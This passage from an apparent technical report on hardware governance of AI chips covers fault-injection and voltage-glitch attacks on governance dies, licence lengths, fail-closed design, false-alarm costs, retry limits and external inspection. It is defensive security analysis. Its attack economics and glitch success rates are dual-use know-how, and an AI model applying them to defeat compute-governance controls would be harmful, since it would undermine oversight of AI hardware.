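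An attack can be nearly worthless or quite profitable depending on how long a licence lasts. In an earlier example, an owner needed an average of 69 days per successful attack. If each success gives one day of use, the machine runs for about 1.4% of the time, compared with 57% for a 90-day licence. Very short licences make honest users depend on a reliable connection to the authority, so Petrie suggests making licences valid for days.

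**Failing closed.** Under OpenTitan's guidelines, a disturbance should easily upset a circuit that grants permission but not one that denies it, so that most glitches lead to a refusal. Stored values can also be chosen to make faults less likely to succeed. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenTitan's start-up code represents "true" and "false" by two long binary patterns instead of 1 and 0. The patterns differ in eight positions, so a fault has to flip exactly those eight bits to turn one into the other.

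Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. If a glitch has a 1.4% chance of corrupting each processor's decision, independently of the others, it corrupts at least two about once in 1,700 attempts. As with repeated checks on one die, a single voltage droop could corrupt all three decisions at once, so the processors need separate regulators or at least different timing. Requiring all three to agree would make cheating harder, but one broken processor could then stop an honest user's machine.

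Petrie's security blocks have a similar problem, because a droop in the compute die's power grid can reach many of them at once. But these blocks are next to the logic they control, so a droop deep enough to fool most of them would probably also corrupt the computation the owner wants to run.

**The governance die needs power that the compute die cannot disturb.** A separate regulator is not enough to meet Huffmire and colleagues' principle of independence, because the regulator's input may also fail. The governance die also needs enough stored energy to refuse permission and erase its temporary keys. A 10-microfarad capacitor can supply 0.1 amperes for 10 microseconds while its voltage falls by only 0.1 volts. The capacitor has to be on the governance die's side of the regulator, and the regulator must prevent current from flowing back towards the compute die. Petrie and Aarne propose a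 battery for the enclosure's sensors, which have to work even when the machine is unplugged.

### The cost of stopping honest users

A governance die that fails closed can also stop a machine whose owner has done nothing wrong, because ordinary AI workloads cause voltage droops that a detector cannot always distinguish from an attack. OpenTitan's guidelines describe a classic problem in which over-sensitive sensors keep resetting the chip.

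Even rare false alarms become expensive in a large cluster. Suppose each governance die raises one false alarm per year, and a training run on 10,000 chips has to stop whenever any die raises one. The run would stop 27 times a day, or about every 53 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the run would lose 19% of its time, which would raise its cost by almost a quarter. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with support from the highest level. Limiting the stops to one a month would require each die to raise a false alarm only once in about 830 years.

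Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more real glitches through. Chip makers traditionally include fuses that can disable a faulty sensor, but OpenTitan's guidelines point out that an attacker could use these fuses too.

A better approach is to match the response to the event. If a droop occurs during a licence check, the governance die can discard the result and retry while the chip runs on its remaining allowance. A chip that requests its next licence a day before the old one expires has plenty of time to retry, so an ordinary droop would not interrupt the user's work.

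Each retry also gives an attacker another chance. If the die allows 100 retries a day and a glitch defeats a single check 1.4% of the time, an attacker has a 76% chance of succeeding within a day. If a glitch has to defeat three independent checks, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Generous retries are therefore safe only with repeated checks.

A malicious customer could trigger a droop detector on purpose, so permanent responses need much stronger evidence than a droop. Petrie and colleagues would destroy the AI chip only if someone tampered with the enclosure, and they keep the tamper-detection system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

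### Would an owner use this route?

An owner who wants to break the rules will look for the cheapest attack, which is unlikely to be one that uses the coupling between dies. As described earlier, attacks through a motherboard's voltage regulator have worked on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $50. Exploiting software bugs can cost even less. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search three open-source security projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs. These included missing fault protections as well as flaws that an attacker could exploit directly. Of 34 older bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, 15 involved flawed checks of permissions, identities or signatures, or data that could change after it was checked.

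A designer with a limited budget should therefore fix the firmware and protect the external supply first. But these weaknesses are also easier to repair than a power path between two dies, which stays in every unit for its lifetime. An update can remove most firmware bugs, and developers can use the same AI agents to find them before release.

The number of chips also matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. If a physical attack takes ten hours of skilled work per chip, attacking 10,000 chips takes about 50 working years. Ansari argues that, for this reason, the most sophisticated physical attacks do not scale, and that governance hardware only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance or leave evidence for inspectors.

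An attack that runs as a program on the compute die would avoid both of these limits. Once it worked on one machine, the owner could easily copy it to the rest, and it would leave no marks on the hardware. Giving each governance die a different key would offer less protection, because every compute die could attack its neighbor at the same time. If recovering one key took almost eleven months, as in an earlier example, an owner with 10,000 machines could recover all their keys in the same eleven months. Differences between units might prevent the program from working everywhere, and nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack. The possibility is still a good reason to limit how often the governance die uses its key and to test the coupling before mass production.

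Checks outside the package can also supplement a governance die. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors, cameras and external measurements of power and network traffic supplement the on-chip mechanisms, and authorities can cut a facility's power as a last resort. If a compromised governance die reported that a busy chip was idle, a meter outside the machine would still show a high power draw.
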